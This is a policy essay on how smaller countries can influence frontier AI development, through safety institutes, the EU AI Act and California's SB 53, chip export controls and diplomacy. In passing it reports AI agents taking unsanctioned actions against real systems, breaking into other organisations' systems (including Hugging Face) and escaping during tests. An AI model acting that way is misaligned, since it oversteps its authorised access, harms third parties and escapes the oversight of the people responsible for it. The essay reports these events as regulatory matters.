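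AI safety research differs from vaccine research because some of the most useful work requires access to unreleased models, which money alone does not buy. Britain's institute has agreements with the major developers, and the new British programme on AI and biological threats will receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). A Norwegian institute might not be offered the same terms, so for this kind of research, the value of influencing a government could grow faster than the country's size. Schubert's argument applies much better to theoretical work and experiments on openly available models.

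### What government institutes do with the money

The British institute is by far the largest in any of the smaller countries. DSIT, the ministry that runs it, allotted it £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports.

Figures for the other institutes are much less reliable. CSIS estimated in October 2024 that most had about $10 million a year, according to veda.ng, a personal website. The numbers below for Singapore, Canada and South Korea come from *AI Safety Institute Landscape*, an unsigned web page, and the Australian one comes from hey.paris, a blog. The unsigned page lists South Korea's annual budget as 10 to 20 million won, too little to pay a single researcher, so its other numbers could be wrong too.

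| Country | Institute's funding or staff | Public work on testing AI |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66 million in 2025–26; more than 100 technical staff | Tests of more than 30 models, a report on frontier trends and free testing software |
| Singapore | About S$10 million a year | A testing framework that names specific technical attacks, and a 2026 starter kit for testing applications |
| Japan | Probably about $10 million a year, if CSIS's estimate applies | Tests for AI that the government buys, repeated after major updates |
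| South Korea | More than 30 staff | A national law under which the government can designate models for regulation |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | Academic research programmes and a planned expansion of the institute |
| Australia | A$29.9 million | The New South Wales framework for state agencies |

The right-hand column includes work by other parts of each government. The United Kingdom is clearly the strongest on published findings about frontier models, but Singapore's methods may be at least as useful to a country that wants to test ordinary AI products.

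The differences in funding have little to do with the size of a country's economy. At rough exchange rates, the British institute costs about $21 for every million dollars of GDP, and the Canadian one about $3. The American equivalent gets $10 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, or about 30 cents per million. Other American agencies also fund relevant research, so this figure understates total American spending. But the comparison suggests that a willing government outside the superpowers can pay for a large share of the world's public testing. Persuading Canada to match the British rate would add more than $40 million a year.

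It is harder to say what the testing achieves. In its annual report, DSIT calls Inspect, the institute's free testing software, an international reference point for AI evaluations. The ministry is praising its own agency, but Inspect is a public good, since people anywhere can use it. Test results reduce risk only if somebody acts on them.

The nineteen unsanctioned actions that the institute reported in July 2026, which agents took against real systems and people, show how hard it is to trace research's influence on policy. OpenAI and Anthropic published similar accounts of their own models that month. In October the British government promised £40 million for a new unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit's purpose closely fits the institute's findings, but by then ministers had also heard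 about the Medicare breach and other incidents at the American developers, and the budget announcement did not credit the evaluation.

It is even less clear that any developer changed a model because of the nineteen events. OpenAI's training pause in September followed a separate incident. Schwab and colleagues note that the institute has no statutory mandate, tests only models companies choose to submit and cannot order changes to them. It can inform and embarrass developers, which may be enough when they already want to fix a problem.

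A Dutch institute with €10 million a year would probably have less access than the British one and no more power. The civil servant in The Hague might do more good by persuading her ministry to spend the same money on grants for open research. She could copy the design of the British institute's fund for outside researchers, which Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes.

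## Do laws in smaller markets change what frontier developers do?

A Dutch grant for open research can help people everywhere without OpenAI's cooperation, but a smaller country's law on frontier models helps the rest of the world only if developers change how they work because of it or a larger government copies it. Developers may change even if nobody copies the law, because a company that sells in many countries sometimes finds it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere than to make a separate product. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012, after the city where the EU makes its rules.

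### When a company follows a foreign rule everywhere

A developer that faces a new European rule can leave the EU, sell a separate version there or follow the rule worldwide. Let M be its profit from the EU before the cost of compliance, S the cost of complying through a separate version, and G the cost of complying everywhere. Leaving earns nothing, a separate version earns M − S, and worldwide compliance earns M − G. The developer therefore follows the rule worldwide only if

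G < M and G < S

Suppose M is $2 billion (the figures in this example are invented). If the rule requires a safety file that costs $5 million to prepare for Europe and $8 million to prepare for every market, the developer will prepare it only for Europe. If the rule requires a model that refuses to help with dangerous pathogens, a separate European model might cost $400 million, while retraining the model everybody uses might cost $150 million. The developer would then retrain the shared model, and Kenyans and Americans would get the safer version too.

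G also includes any sales the developer loses elsewhere. A rule that delayed each new model by two months could cost billions if the developer followed it worldwide while its competitors did not. Such a rule might greatly lower catastrophic risk, but it is also the kind that a developer has most reason to follow only in Europe.

Developers can confine a rule's effect to Europe by releasing products there later or not at all. Meta and Apple both did this in 2024, and neither decision made anyone outside Europe safer. Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation, while Apple postponed its AI features on European iPhones.

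### Whether AI compliance can differ by market

Christoph (2026), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, thinks AI laws are less likely than the EU's data protection law to change what companies do in other markets. Companies that rebuilt their databases to comply with the data protection law had little reason to keep a weaker system running elsewhere. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the risk assessments and disclosures that come with it. Building the model is the expensive part, so a second set of documents adds little to the cost.

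Iradukunda (2025), whom they also cite, replies that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself. Customising a model for each market is expensive, so companies that sign the code should end up applying it worldwide. Christoph partly agrees, because he makes an exception for frontier models. He accepts that EU rules might eventually require changes to these models, but only if the EU specifies the changes early enough to influence their design.

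Much depends on the particular measure.

| Measure | Could a developer confine it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Technical documents and copyright policy | Yes, cheaply |
| Filters that block dangerous requests | Yes, by switching them on according to the user's location |
| Training a model to refuse dangerous requests | Only by maintaining a second version |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Hardly, since one set of tests covers the same model everywhere |
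| Protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft | No, because a thief can copy them from wherever security is weakest |

The last two rows are the most promising for reducing global risk. But a test only produces information. A developer that discovers a danger could still add a filter for European users alone, though it would then have to explain to everyone else why it had left them unprotected.

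In June, Anthropic shut down two models worldwide because of an American order that depended on users' nationality. European rules depend on where a company sells its product, which is much easier to control, so the shutdown does not show that companies can't treat users differently by market.

### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers of all such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The act adds duties for models that may pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must address dangers such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new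 transparency requirements*. They must also test their models, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

Leicht points out that the EU has repeatedly delayed enforcement of the act. The latest delay, made by amendments in 2026, moved the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, including frontier models, still began on schedule on 2 August 2026. Leicht thinks the act's general weaknesses apply least to its rules for these models.

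The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a developer can comply with the law. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show another way that it complies. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026). xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no major Chinese developer.

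Under the code, a developer has to write a safety framework listing the risks that would make it hold back a model. It also has to report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, and in most cases let independent evaluators test the model.

Changes in what developers publish that the code clearly caused are hard to find. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all at least a year before the code was ready. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. Meta already had one when it refused to sign the code. The most plausible exception is xAI, which missed its May 2025 deadline for a final framework, signed the code's safety chapter at the end of July and published the framework in August. The timing suggests that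 the code helped, though xAI had already promised to publish a framework.

### What the EU added to California's law

California passed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, two months after the EU published the code. Many of the same companies must comply with both, so the code's added effect is limited to what those companies would not have done to comply with the California law.

| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 |
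|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Above 10²⁶, with most duties only for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office | Developer must publish it |
| Independent testing | Expected in most cases under the code | Developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
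| Regulator's main powers | Demand documents, test models, order changes or a withdrawal | Sue for penalties |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

California does about as much as the EU to make developers publish their plans, and arguably more. It also requires large developers to report their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The EU mainly adds a regulator that can investigate beyond the published documents and order a developer to act. The EU can also fine a developer with sales of $20 billion a year up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

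Leicht doubts that the code added enough beyond SB 53 to justify the effort safety advocates put into it. Much of that effort came before California passed SB 53, so the advocates could not have relied on that law. But he has a point about future work, because another year spent on transparency in Brussels would probably add little to what California already requires. A year spent on independent testing might add more.

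The European rules may also have given regulators information that California's would not have required. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* indicates that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Under SB 53, a loss of control generally counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so OpenAI might not have had to report the attack to California. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so the notification probably gave regulators more detail about an incident they knew of.

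Warning signs could go unreported under both laws. A comparison that Schwab and colleagues cite found that neither law requires developers to report near misses or provides a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. A developer whose agents tried and failed to escape fifty times might not have to report any of the attempts.

### The Commission's powers in practice

The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and require the developer to correct problems. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model or make the developer withdraw or recall it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These powers matter more for global risk than fines do, because a developer that has to fix a model for Europe may decide to fix it everywhere.

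At the end of August, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. Some concerned security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor their models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that these went to about ten companies and that about twenty others received questions about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts the number of companies asked about copyright at more than thirty. A developer that gives misleading answers risks a fine.

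The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient. In early December, the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies but could delay the decision until January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson said that it had so far sent only requests for information. The Commission has therefore obtained information but has not yet forced anyone to change a frontier model.

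The proceedings could also decide whether the act covers models that a company has not released. The act exempts research and testing, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model escaped and affected the European market. Four members of the European Parliament think the exemption does leave a gap. Bloomberg's sources suggest getting around it by treating the escapes as evidence that the companies had assessed their risks badly.

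Whether the act covers internal models matters a great deal for catastrophic risk. A developer may keep its most capable system in-house for months before selling it, and a dangerous loss of control could happen during that time. If the act applies only after a system escapes, the Commission can do little to prevent carelessness before then, though the threat of later punishment might make developers more careful.

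The EU may also struggle to evaluate the models. The AI Office has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Agence Europe earlier counted 140, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. The Commission needed months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos after the American export orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. Washington can therefore limit European oversight of a model by keeping it out of Europe.

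### How much one member state can do

Most EU laws need approval from both the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments vote. In the Council, at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, must vote in favor. The Netherlands has about 18 million of the EU's 450 million people, or 4 percent. It can't block a law alone, because blocking one takes at least four states with more than 35 percent of the population.

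Large states have more influence within the EU. In November 2023, late in the negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models underlying general-purpose AI and proposed self-regulation instead. They have about 47 percent of the EU's population, so they needed only one more country to block the law. The final act kept binding duties but relied on a code of practice for the details. An official who had changed the German government's position that month could have affected the rules for every frontier model sold in Europe. Changing the Dutch government's position would have mattered only if the Netherlands had then persuaded other countries or supplied a missing vote.

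Now that the law exists, national governments have less say over frontier developers, because the Commission enforces this part of the act. Governments can still send officials to work temporarily at the Commission's AI Office. If 40 people work on AI safety there, one more adds 2.5 percent to the staff with direct authority over the models. The civil servant in The Hague might influence developers more in such a post than by working on the Dutch position on the next law, if she has the technical knowledge to evaluate the developers' answers.

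### Laws outside the EU

Schwab and colleagues provide the best evidence on other countries' laws. In June and July 2026, they collected laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills from the EU, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They used only original texts, divided them into individual provisions and asked outside experts to check the results. They also recorded when they had completed a search on a subject and found no provision, so a blank in their data usually means they looked and found nothing.

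They examined four kinds of provision: assessment of large-scale risks, evaluation of models, prohibitions and their monitoring, and reporting of serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions of at least three kinds, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Most of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to evaluate their models.

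These findings suggest that q, the chance that a smaller country's policy affects frontier development, is very low for most existing rules. Guidance on how a Kenyan ministry can buy AI safely gives OpenAI no reason to retrain a model. Prohibitions were also nearly four times as likely to cover what people do with AI as what a system can do. A ban on fraud with AI-generated voices, for example, applies to the fraudster, and only after the developer has released the model.

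The study is a working paper that used AI to extract much of the data, and it leaves out national security rules and voluntary agreements between governments and companies. Britain's institute tests unreleased models under such agreements, so a count of legal provisions understates the institute's influence. The 22 percent figure also counts a minor reporting duty the same as a power to withdraw a model.

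South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is the best example of what one mid-sized market can require. Its safety duties apply to models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and meet other criteria. Their developers must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for responding to incidents. Large foreign companies must also appoint a representative in the country. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government has promised at least a year without fines.

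OpenAI is unlikely to leave South Korea over this law. The company said in 2025 that only the United States had more paying ChatGPT subscribers. But the law is easy to accept partly because it requires little that developers don't already do for the EU and California. If South Korea instead required two months of independent testing before each release, OpenAI could release its models there two months late. South Korea produces about 1.5 percent of world GDP and the EU about 18 percent, so a developer would lose much less by delaying a release in South Korea than in the EU.

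The Korean law may be more valuable as insurance. If Congress overrode California's law and the EU weakened its own, South Korea would still require risk assessments. Several countries could also adopt the same rule. The United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have about two-thirds of the EU's GDP, so a common testing requirement would raise M considerably. None of the five requires testing yet, though Australia has promised a law that would require developers to allow independent evaluation.

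### Whether enforcement yields to Washington

Leicht argues that a frontier developer can ask the US government for help whenever a European rule becomes too burdensome, and that the EU will then give way. He thinks the EU could most easily use its market to change what foreign companies do the first time, when few politicians were paying attention. Its data protection law had years to become established before it met serious opposition. AI rules attracted attention from the beginning, and Leicht expects even a Democratic president to resist them.

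Canada was about to start taxing large technology companies 3 percent of their revenue from Canadian users when President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June 2025. Canada withdrew it two days later, the day before the first payments were due. Despite this concession, Trump broke off the talks again in October over an advertisement by the province of Ontario.

About three-quarters of Canada's goods exports go to the United States, compared with roughly a fifth of the EU's exports outside the bloc, so Canada had much more to lose. A tax also takes money directly from American companies, whereas a requirement to test models might cost them little. The case therefore supports Leicht most strongly for countries that depend on American trade and adopt rules that American companies strongly oppose. South Korea may be another example. It promised in a November 2025 trade statement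 that its digital services rules would not discriminate against American companies.

Other governments have resisted US pressure. Britain kept its digital services tax when it made a trade deal with the United States in May 2025. France, Austria and Italy introduced similar taxes despite threats from the first Trump administration, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026), citing Politico. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under its digital competition law. RedState's *Europe Has Been Cashing in on American Tech* (2026), which supports retaliation, lists both fines among its complaints.

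The clearest counterexample is from July 2026, when the Commission fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search results and for restricting app developers. Trump said he would open an investigation that could lead to tariffs (Ingham, 2026, *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*). The Commission kept the fine, and in September Google changed how it displays search results. On 28 November, a Townhall columnist was still urging Trump to start the investigation formally (*Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans*, 2026). The EU thus appears to have enforced an expensive rule and gone at least four months without suffering the specific retaliation Trump had threatened.

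Threats can also affect enforcement without making anyone reverse a decision. According to the Financial Times, as relayed by Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale*, tariff threats influenced how the Commission handled cases against American companies over the previous eighteen months and revealed internal divisions over how firmly to apply the new rules. One European official said they avoid needless provocations over technology. Anthony Whelan, the EU's most senior competition official, denied that geopolitical pressure stops the Commission from opening investigations. An EU official told The New Indian Express that the bloc might hesitate to use all its powers under the AI Act against American companies, because Europe depends on their technology.

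Leicht's claim is therefore too strong for the EU as a whole, but it may be right about the measures that matter most here. A fine for Google does not show that the Commission would withdraw the best American model from European hospitals and companies, because Europeans would lose the model immediately and Washington would probably retaliate. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, whether it is willing to demand changes to their internal testing will be much better evidence than its competition cases.

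Even successful enforcement may have no effect outside Europe. When the EU's competition law required Apple to allow rival app stores on iPhones, Apple allowed them in the EU but kept its restrictions in the United States. Anyone using these cases to estimate q has to multiply the chance that the EU enforces a rule by the chance that developers then apply it worldwide. If each is 50 percent (invented figures), q is only 25 percent, before counting the chance that another government copies the rule.

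### Whether foreign rules discredit safety policy in America

Leicht thinks that development-focused work abroad also harms safety advocates in the United States. Opponents accuse them of trying to import European regulation, and "European-style" is an unhelpful label in American politics. He adds that advocates made this worse by announcing that they wanted foreign laws to constrain American companies. If he is right, a European rule could lower risk in Europe's market and still have a negative ΔR, because it makes an American law less likely.

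Most of the complaints about Europe in Townhall and RedState are about competition fines, platform rules and taxes. Townhall, for example, accuses the EU of taxing and fining American companies because its own companies cannot compete with them. Europe would attract much of this hostility even if it had no rules for frontier models.

American opponents of AI regulation also have many reasons unrelated to Europe. Trump has called existential risk from AI a "hoax" (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*), so he would presumably oppose a safety law from a US state too. The technology companies that want Congress to override state laws are opposing American rules.

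The European rules did not stop California from passing SB 53 a month after the EU's duties took effect, or New York from passing its own law. But both states are strongly Democratic, so they are a poor test of how a Republican senator would react to rules associated with Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic have since asked for national rules, which makes it harder to present such rules as a foreign idea.

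European officials can still make the problem worse. According to Uuk, Virkkunen has promised to keep seeking a global agreement on AI security despite American resistance. A public campaign like this gives opponents more material than a confidential request for test results. Leicht doesn't measure how much support an American bill loses when it is labelled European. Researchers could test this with a survey, describing the same reporting duty as Californian to half the respondents and as European to the other half, then comparing their answers.

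## What chip suppliers and diplomats from smaller states can obtain from Washington and Beijing

The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea each supply something that frontier developers can't easily replace. OpenAI, for example, could lose all its Dutch customers without much trouble, but it couldn't train its next models without chips that only Dutch machines can print. Most smaller countries have nothing comparable to withhold, so they have to persuade the American and Chinese governments.

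### From the printing machine to the finished chip

A lithography machine uses light to print circuits on thin silicon discs called wafers. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines and one of three companies that can build advanced DUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *European think tank suggests punitive DUV machine export ban*. The other two, Nikon and Canon, are Japanese.

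Before printing, another machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. Japanese companies dominate the market for both the machine and the chemical. The chip factory then prints and etches one layer after another. Taiwan's TSMC owns the factories that do this for nearly all leading AI chips. Finally, the processor is packaged with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply it with data quickly. South Korean companies make most of that memory.

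The shares below are rounded estimates for 2025.

| Product | Country | Share of the world market |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Netherlands | 100 percent |
| Coating machines and advanced photoresist | Japan | About 90 percent of each |
| Silicon wafers | Japan | About half |
| Contract chipmaking | Taiwan | About 70 percent of revenue, and about 90 percent of the most advanced processors |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | About 80 percent |

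American companies design most AI chips and write most of the software for designing them. They also make many of the machines that etch and inspect wafers, so the United States could disrupt this supply chain as badly as any of the four smaller suppliers could.

### Why a supplier may be unable to refuse

The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, so Washington can forbid ASML to ship a machine to China. Washington can't use the rule to make the Dutch government license a shipment to Taiwan, so in that narrow legal sense the Netherlands is free to withhold machines from the factories that supply American developers.

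Washington could retaliate, however. ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego and couldn't finish any of the machines without it. Cutting off the light source would also hurt American chip companies, so Washington would hesitate to do it. But Tech Policy Press's *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* argues that the Netherlands has far fewer substitutes for American markets and components than the United States has for Dutch consent.

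The suppliers also depend on the United States for their security. Japan and South Korea host tens of thousands of American troops, and the Netherlands relies on NATO. Taiwan is in the weakest position, because it buys American weapons and hopes for American help if China attacks. If its government withheld chips from OpenAI and Google, Americans would lose one of their main reasons to defend the island.

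TSMC also earns about three-quarters of its revenue from North American customers. ASML earned €32.7 billion in 2025, a third of it from China, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Most of the other €22 billion or so came from Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, whose factories make the chips that American developers use.

Other European countries might not agree to share the economic cost of a confrontation with Washington. Each EU member decides its own export controls, so the Dutch government could act without the other 26, and Washington can put pressure on it alone. The EU's defence against such pressure is its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law that allows broad economic countermeasures. Using it requires a qualified majority of member states, and it had never been used when CSIS wrote *How Could Europe Respond to Future U.S. Threats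 to Greenland?* According to OSW, a Polish research institute, the EU could not find a majority for it in January 2026, after Trump announced tariffs in his campaign to take over Greenland. European governments that would not use it over Danish territory seem unlikely to use it to defend a Dutch embargo on AI chips.

### Who decided the controls on ASML

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* reports that American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. US export rules generally covered a foreign product only if American parts made up more than 25 percent of its value. The Commerce Department audited the machine and found that it fell below this threshold.

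The Americans then needed Dutch consent. They held at least four rounds of talks, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale in June 2019. The licence expired unused at the end of that month. In July, White House officials gave Rutte an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology, and the Dutch government did not renew the licence. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

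In September 2023 the Netherlands began to require licences for ASML's more advanced DUV machines. A month later the United States restricted two older models without Dutch agreement, on the grounds that they contained some American parts, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. Members of parliament asked what this meant for Dutch sovereignty. In September 2024 the Dutch government regained control of licences for the two models by matching the American restriction with one of its own. ASML could then apply to The Hague instead of Washington, as an American regulation allowed, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024).

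Dutch ministers present these decisions as their own. Reinette Klever, the trade minister in 2024, said she had acted "for reasons of security" and would judge each application separately (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). Prime Minister Dick Schoof said in January 2025 that the Netherlands and the United States were "aligned" on China, but also that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" (Bloomberg, *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says*, 2025). Both could be true. We can't tell from the licences alone how independent the Dutch were, because a government would issue the same refusals whether it agreed with Washington or gave in to it.

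Washington started the campaign in 2018 and acted first on the two older DUV models. The Dutch government had the final say on the EUV machine, which shows that its consent had some value, but it used that power to give Washington what it wanted.

A bill in Congress could limit the Netherlands' ability to refuse American export controls. The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China. If they didn't, Washington could impose the restrictions itself. The bill would also end ASML's servicing of machines already in China, and the company's chief financial officer warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that China has threatened heavy penalties for foreign companies that break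 contracts to comply with other countries' sanctions, so ASML might have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November, "We will not simply be told what to do" (Bakolia, *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*). On 30 November other EU trade ministers offered him support, and France promised a response if the law harmed European companies (The Straits Times, *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*). The Dutch therefore have more backing than Denmark had in January, though nobody has yet had to carry out a threat.

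It is unclear whether a Dutch victory would lower catastrophic risk. The Dutch government is defending ASML's sales, and Huawei uses DUV machines to make AI chips. But ASML's chief executive warns that tighter curbs would speed up China's work on its own machines. The Netherlands is asking for fewer controls in its biggest current dispute over chips, which matters to anyone who wants it to restrain AI development.

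### How China answered the Nexperia takeover

Nexperia makes basic chips for cars and household electronics. It is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, and about 80 percent of its production capacity is in China (Ashar, 2025, *Is the automotive industry facing another chip crisis?*). Nexperia doesn't make AI chips, but its case shows what can happen when a smaller country takes control of a company that matters to both the United States and China.

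The United States put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in December 2024. The following June, American officials told the Dutch that Zhang Xuezheng, chief executive of Wingtech's subsidiary Nexperia, would almost certainly have to go for the company to escape the restrictions, according to court papers described in DutchNews' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). In September 2025 Washington adopted the "Affiliates Rule", which extended the blacklist to majority-owned subsidiaries such as Nexperia (Morgan Lewis, *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures*, 2025).

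On 30 September the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a 1952 law that gave him power over Nexperia's decisions. A Dutch court suspended Zhang soon afterwards in a separate case brought by Nexperia officials. Karremans denied any foreign pressure, and there were domestic reasons to act. Judges found that Zhang had ordered Nexperia to buy $200 million worth of silicon wafers from another of his companies, though Nexperia needed only about a third of them.

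Within days, on 4 October, China's commerce ministry retaliated by banning Nexperia's Chinese unit and subcontractors from exporting certain parts. Carmakers around the world ran short of chips, and Honda had to halt production of some cars. China lifted the ban after Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of October, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. Karremans welcomed the news and said the two superpowers had "informed" the Netherlands about their deal (Government of the Netherlands, *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025*, 2025).

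The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act, 19 November 2025* (2025) credits constructive meetings with Chinese officials. Those talks may have helped, but the main deal was between Washington and Beijing. The United States also suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, which the Dutch could hardly have achieved alone.

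According to the officials the Dutch court appointed to oversee Nexperia, Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries, which have in effect separated from the rest of the group (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). In November 2026 the court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing the company or face fines, which Wingtech puts at up to €300 million. Wingtech says the ruling has no legal effect in China. The Netherlands has kept control of the headquarters but not of the factories on which much of Nexperia's production depends.

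### Using chips to slow American developers

No smaller country appears to have withheld chips or chipmaking equipment to slow American AI development. The Dutch controls targeted China and had American support, and the Nexperia order was meant to keep production and know-how in Europe. In January 2026, during the dispute over Greenland, the Dutch think tank DenkWerk proposed limiting ASML's exports to put pressure on the United States (NL Times, *Block U.S. from EU markets, restrict ASML exports, Dutch think tank urges*). The Dutch government did not adopt the idea.

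The closest precedent is probably Japan's pressure on South Korea, another smaller country. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export controls on three chipmaking materials that South Korea needed. This encouraged South Korea to depend less on Japan. Its companies found other suppliers and developed some of the materials at home, and Japan removed the controls in 2023. Japan was able to act without American sponsorship, but its target was a country of similar strength.

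An embargo might also take a long time to slow anyone down. If the Netherlands stopped exporting EUV machines, TSMC would keep using the ones it has. IO+ reports that output at Chinese factories would suffer within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped maintaining their machines, and the delay might be similar in Taiwan. Taiwan could have an effect much sooner by halting chip exports, but American developers would still have the chips they had already installed.

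Suppose a developer expects to double its computing power over the next year, and an embargo halves its chip deliveries (invented figures). It would end the year with 1.5 times its original computing power, a quarter less than it planned. It could make up some of the difference by moving chips from serving customers to training. An embargo on American companies alone would also help their Chinese competitors, which could make the race worse.

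Smaller countries may do better by asking for something in return when Washington wants their help. In 2019 the United States needed Dutch consent to stop an EUV sale. The Dutch government could have asked for a commitment on AI in exchange, though few officials were thinking about frontier models then. Today it might offer stricter limits on servicing chipmaking machines in China if Washington guaranteed that European regulators could test American models. A civil servant in The Hague could work on such an offer with the officials who issue export licences. If Congress passes the MATCH Act, though, Washington will have less need for Dutch consent.

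### What diplomacy has produced on AI

Governments have signed many texts on AI since 2023. Political scientist Michal Natorski (2025, in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*) finds that states still make the decisive choices in international AI forums, but that these forums mostly produce non-binding commitments. Anyone estimating the value of this work has to ask whether a developer or superpower later changed its behavior.

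| Forum | Texts | Known changes in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | The Bletchley Declaration (2023), company promises in Seoul (2024), declarations in Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026) | Some companies published their first safety frameworks |
| UN panel and dialogue | A General Assembly resolution (2025) that created both | None yet among frontier developers |
| Network of AI safety institutes | A joint mission statement (2024) | Members run joint tests and compare methods |
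| Singapore Consensus | A list of research priorities (2025) | None that is easy to trace |

The summits have the strongest record. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Several developers also agreed to let governments test models before release. Some of this would probably have happened without the summit, because leading companies had already promised the White House in July 2023 to allow outside testing.

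The promises that companies made at the Seoul summit probably changed more. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their safety frameworks in February 2025, just before the deadline set in Seoul. South Korea and Britain, the hosts, could not have ordered an American company to do this. Instead, they offered publicity, set a date and made it embarrassing for a company to be left out. The companies still wrote their own standards, so publishing a framework may have changed little inside some of them.

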